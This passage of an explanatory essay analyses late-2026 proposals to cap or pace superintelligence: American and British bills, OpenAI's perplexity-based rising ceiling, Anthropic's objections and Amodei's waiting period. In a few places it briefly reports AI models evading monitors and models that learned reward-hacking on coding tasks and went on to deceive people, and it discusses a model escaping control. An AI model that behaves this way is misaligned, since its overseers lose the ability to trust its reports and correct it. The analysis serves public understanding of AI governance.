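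The bill is very unlikely to become law in its present form. Republicans control the current Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules. If the bill has not passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again. They may have more success in changing the debate. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) places the bill among calls from industry and government to pause the most advanced development. Sanders also attended a September conference on AI alongside Republicans, including Steve Bannon.

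### Sobel's bill in the British Parliament

In September 2026, Alex Sobel, a Member of Parliament (MP), introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit the development of artificial superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

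That answer probably decides the bill's fate. It is a private member's bill, which an MP introduces without the government. The House of Commons normally sets aside only 13 Fridays in a session for these bills, and many MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies. Opponents can keep talking until the time runs out, unless at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate. Sobel could not reach 100 with only the MPs who signed the letter, because some of the signatories are peers, who cannot vote in the Commons. If a bill has not been debated by the end of the day, a single MP can stop it from advancing by objecting.

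Private members' bills have nevertheless changed British law in important ways. Parliament used them to abolish the death penalty for murder in 1965 and to legalise most abortions in 1967. In both cases the government allowed time for debate and let MPs vote as they wished. Sobel would need Burnham to do something similar.

Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has proposed a different law. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for protections across the whole AI supply chain and a single regulator able to enforce them. In it, Sobel said that regulation should be proportionate and concentrate on the greatest risks. A ban on superintelligence would fit that approach if superintelligence is the greatest risk, and a government that rejects the ban could still accept the regulator. However, Breese's *UK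 wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) describes a government that wants to lead on AI regulation but is struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

A British ban would matter less than an American one. It would affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the work to California. The ban's main value would be as an example to other countries.

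### Too late or too early

Both legislatures face the same choice about where to draw the line. The wordings already proposed differ greatly in what they would do to a leading model of late 2026:

| Legal test | Would it cover the model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks (the 2025 statement) | No | One stubborn weakness keeps a dangerous system legal |
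| Could destroy or disempower humanity (the American bill) | Probably not | Nobody can test it directly |
| Matches humans across a broad range of tasks (the September summary) | Arguably | Covers useful systems well short of superintelligence |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research (the first precursor trait) | Probably | Covers general programming models |

A narrow definition of superintelligence leaves useful products legal, but officials might not be able to prove that a system meets it until someone has built the system. By then a court order might be useless. A broad definition lets officials act while people are still in control, but it also bans things that people value and that may never hurt anyone.

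Faster progress makes the choice harder. Suppose officials need a year to test a model, win in court and have it shut down. They then have to draw the line at least a year of progress below the point of danger. If AI development doubles in speed, a year brings as much progress as two did before, so they have to set the line lower, closer to the models people already use.

Congress could ease the problem by reserving the outright ban for systems that meet a narrow definition of superintelligence and treating the precursor traits as a reason for inspection. A developer that expected its next model to speed up AI research would have to notify the department before training and wait for permission. The department could refuse, or allow the work under supervision. Only people who hid a project or defied an order to stop would face prison.

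This would give officials wide discretion, and it would work only if they could tell which models were dangerous. But the engineer with the 30% forecast would no longer have to guess how a jury would view it. She would report it, and if the department told her to stop, she would know that continuing was a crime.

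## OpenAI's proposal for a ceiling that rises with safety

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the essay *People must remain in control of the future* that the leading AI companies agree among themselves on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The companies would loosen these limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

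Altman and Brockman still consider it imperative to build smarter AI. But Constantin quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, and that every leading company should make the same commitment. In 2023, they and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever called stopping superintelligence "unintuitively risky and difficult", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*. By April 2026, Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*).

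### Why perfect alignment might not be enough

Altman and Brockman write that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Aguirre made the same argument with his story of the commander who keeps approving an AI adviser's plans because he cannot judge them.

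People in that position also couldn't tell whether a later version of the system had slightly different aims, because they couldn't distinguish a good plan from a subtly bad one. An off switch would be of limited use to them because they wouldn't know when to press it.

If this argument is right and perfect alignment would not keep people in control, better alignment methods alone cannot justify raising the proposed ceiling indefinitely. People would also have to understand the systems better or become more capable themselves.

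It isn't clear what "more capable" would mean. People who use AI can already do things they couldn't do without it, and if that help counted toward the ceiling, every new model would raise it. Suppose the ceiling is always 20% above what people can do with the best AI they have, and a person with a tool counts as being as capable as the tool. If each new model reached the ceiling, then after ten rounds the ceiling would be about six times as high (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), even if nobody understood the systems any better. Ability has no natural unit, so the percentages only illustrate the problem. To avoid it, the companies would have to measure how well people can check an AI system's work without relying on that system.

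### What perplexity measures

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist had made the case for this eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data.

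A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th one probability *p*ᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

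The average inside the exponential is called the loss. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.77, and their average is 1.39. The exponential of 1.39 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4, which means its average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

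Unlike the caps on computation in Aguirre's proposal and the MIRI draft, a cap on perplexity does not weaken when developers learn to train equally good models with less computation. Developers also measure loss throughout pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and can forecast it from smaller runs, so they could stop a run before it passed the limit. Most tests of ability, by contrast, need a finished model.

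Scores from different companies are hard to compare. In the example, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1/256. If another company's model gave the same text the same probability but divided it into eight tokens, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, even though it predicted the text no better. Counting characters instead of tokens would solve this, but the choice of test text also affects the score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI's own graph may not correct for a change in how text is divided into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

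### Comparing the score with human ability

A limit on how far AI may exceed people seems to need a human score as a starting point. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues tested people directly in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) and found that people were consistently worse at next-token prediction than even fairly small models of the time. By this measure AI overtook people years ago, when it was still much worse than they were at most kinds of work. Comparing raw perplexity therefore shows very little about who would be in control.

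Companies could instead find the loss at which models match human experts on other tests, and base the ceiling on that. This would work only if the relation between loss and ability stayed steady, and because loss is an average, it can hide the changes that matter most. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the decisive step in a difficult argument, and a new model gives the right token a probability of 50%, where the old one gave it 1%. The loss falls by only ln 50 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.004. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

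Pachocki acknowledges some of these difficulties. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), he lists four: comparing companies, the gap between perplexity and tests that people can act on, progress outside pretraining, and an unknown floor on perplexity. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a perplexity of 1, and nobody knows how close today's models are to the floor.

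Altman and Brockman partly avoid the need for a human score by basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. A company would use perplexity to tell when it had reached that threshold, and would have to pass a monitoring test to cross it. This is more sensible than trying to calculate how much smarter a model is than a person, but the companies would still need to agree on what counts as adequate monitoring. That won't be easy when newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, are sometimes better at evading monitors.

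### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and offered to work with others on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not the loss values.

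Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Anthropic compared loss with its own capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the research group whose index Anthropic adapted, notes that most of Anthropic's benchmarks are internal, so outsiders cannot fully check the scores.

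| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

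OpenAI's graph supports Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz reads it as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and a rapid improvement since GPT-5.3. A ceiling set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, including its first reasoning models. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on.)

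In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap for reasoning models that anyone can download. Scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast among models with the same perplexity as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could cut the speed of progress by about half at most. That would still be valuable, since it would cancel a doubling like the one METR estimated at Anthropic.

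Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in 500 contains a Z, and the model gives each a probability of one in a million. Those tokens would add nearly 0.03 to its average loss (ln 1,000,000 ÷ 500 ≈ 0.028). If OpenAI's figures use the same units, that is about the same as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. An inspector would probably notice a missing letter, but a developer could weaken a model in many less obvious ways that customers wouldn't mind.

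The third objection is the most serious because it concerns safety directly. A cap on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. It rewards results, and a model can sometimes get the reward by cheating. According to Sina Finance's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), Anthropic found in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations.

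Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the time under a cap to find better training methods. Models might then improve sharply when the cap rose. This is a near-term worry because Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

Perplexity could still be useful. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity cap would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing development. Kaplan would add measures of general ability, of how well models evade monitoring and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Another Anthropic proposal, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, adds how companies allocate their computing power. If a model had to stay within every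 limit, a developer would gain little by gaming one of them. But with more measures, the companies would have more to disagree about.

### Amodei's waiting period and the employees' letter

On the same day as the OpenAI essay, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but wants to slow down enough to develop it safely. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), had called on companies to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

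Under the law, companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or began using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The law is close to OpenAI's ceiling, except that a public authority would enforce it.

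Amodei also proposes a waiting period to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Evaluators would study the model during that time. This rule is neater than the first precursor trait in the Sanders and Casar bill, because a model that can speed up research would stay legal and only one use of it would be delayed. Officials would still have to define "significantly", since a company could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

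Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time such waits would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model:

| Length of wait | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
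| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The gains are small, probably because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Anthropic has committed to trying the 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland's group supports the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China.

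In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, had already signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A trustworthy shared measure of capability would be one such tool. Asking for the means to slow down is more modest than Amodei's legislation, and people can support it even if they disagree about when to use those means. The letter also gave governments a central role, whereas OpenAI's proposal begins with the companies.

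### No number, no enforcer and no penalty

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not specify the first limit, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal, since companies can agree that they need a limit before they agree on a number. But the number matters a lot. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph includes an internal model that scored much better than GPT-6.2. A limit below that model's score would require a real sacrifice from OpenAI, while one far above it would not restrict the company for now.

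The companies' best argument for shared rules is that a cautious company otherwise falls behind. Two companies might both prefer that each spend six months on safety, yet neither wants to wait alone while the other wins its customers. OpenAI cites its September training pause as an example of what a company loses by acting alone. This is a good reason for a common rule, but an agreement without inspections or penalties would not remove the incentive to cheat. Perplexity is an internal figure, so a company could misreport it unless someone inside could check it. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also face antitrust challenges.

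Amodei's plan addresses most of this because embedded evaluators could check the figures and the government could block a model. But it has drawn a different criticism. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. Amodei had already acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation drew this accusation.

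The charge is plausible for some of the rules. Audits and resident evaluators cost a large company relatively little, but they could be a serious burden for a small one that wanted to build frontier models. A ceiling on capability would have the opposite effect, because the leading companies would reach it first and their rivals could then catch up. Parts of Amodei's plan, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also count against the charge. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would not let companies escape liability by complying with the federal one. A company that mainly wanted protection would usually ask for the opposite. A rule that suits Anthropic could still be a good rule, so critics need to show which provisions would shut out competitors without making anyone safer.

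### The burden of proof at each threshold

The 2025 statement puts the burden of proof on developers from the start. Under a rising ceiling, developers need no special proof for anything below the current limit, and people who think the limit is too high have to persuade whoever sets it. The burden moves to developers only at the threshold, where they have to show "sufficient safeguards", which could be a much weaker standard than scientific consensus.

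This arrangement largely meets Dean Ball's objection that safety research can't be done speculatively. A rising ceiling lets researchers build a slightly stronger system, study it and use what they learn to decide the next step. If each step were small enough for people to recover from its failures, this would be a better way to gather evidence than extrapolating from much weaker models.

But nobody knows which step would be the first to fail irreversibly. If each step had a 2% chance of causing permanent loss of control, the risk over ten steps would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A company could pass nine thresholds safely and treat that record as evidence that the tenth would be safe too, even if the tenth model was the first that could escape.

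The difference between the two approaches therefore depends on where the first limit is set. If the companies set it at today's best models and applied the standard strictly, none could easily pass, because METR found that even Anthropic's detailed risk report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. The ceiling would then work much like the statement's prohibition, but at a lower level of capability. If they set it well above today's models, they could keep building for years before they had to prove anything. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they do not explain how society would decide. OpenAI had written in *Governance of superintelligence* in 2023 that people around the world should democratically decide on the bounds for AI, and that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.
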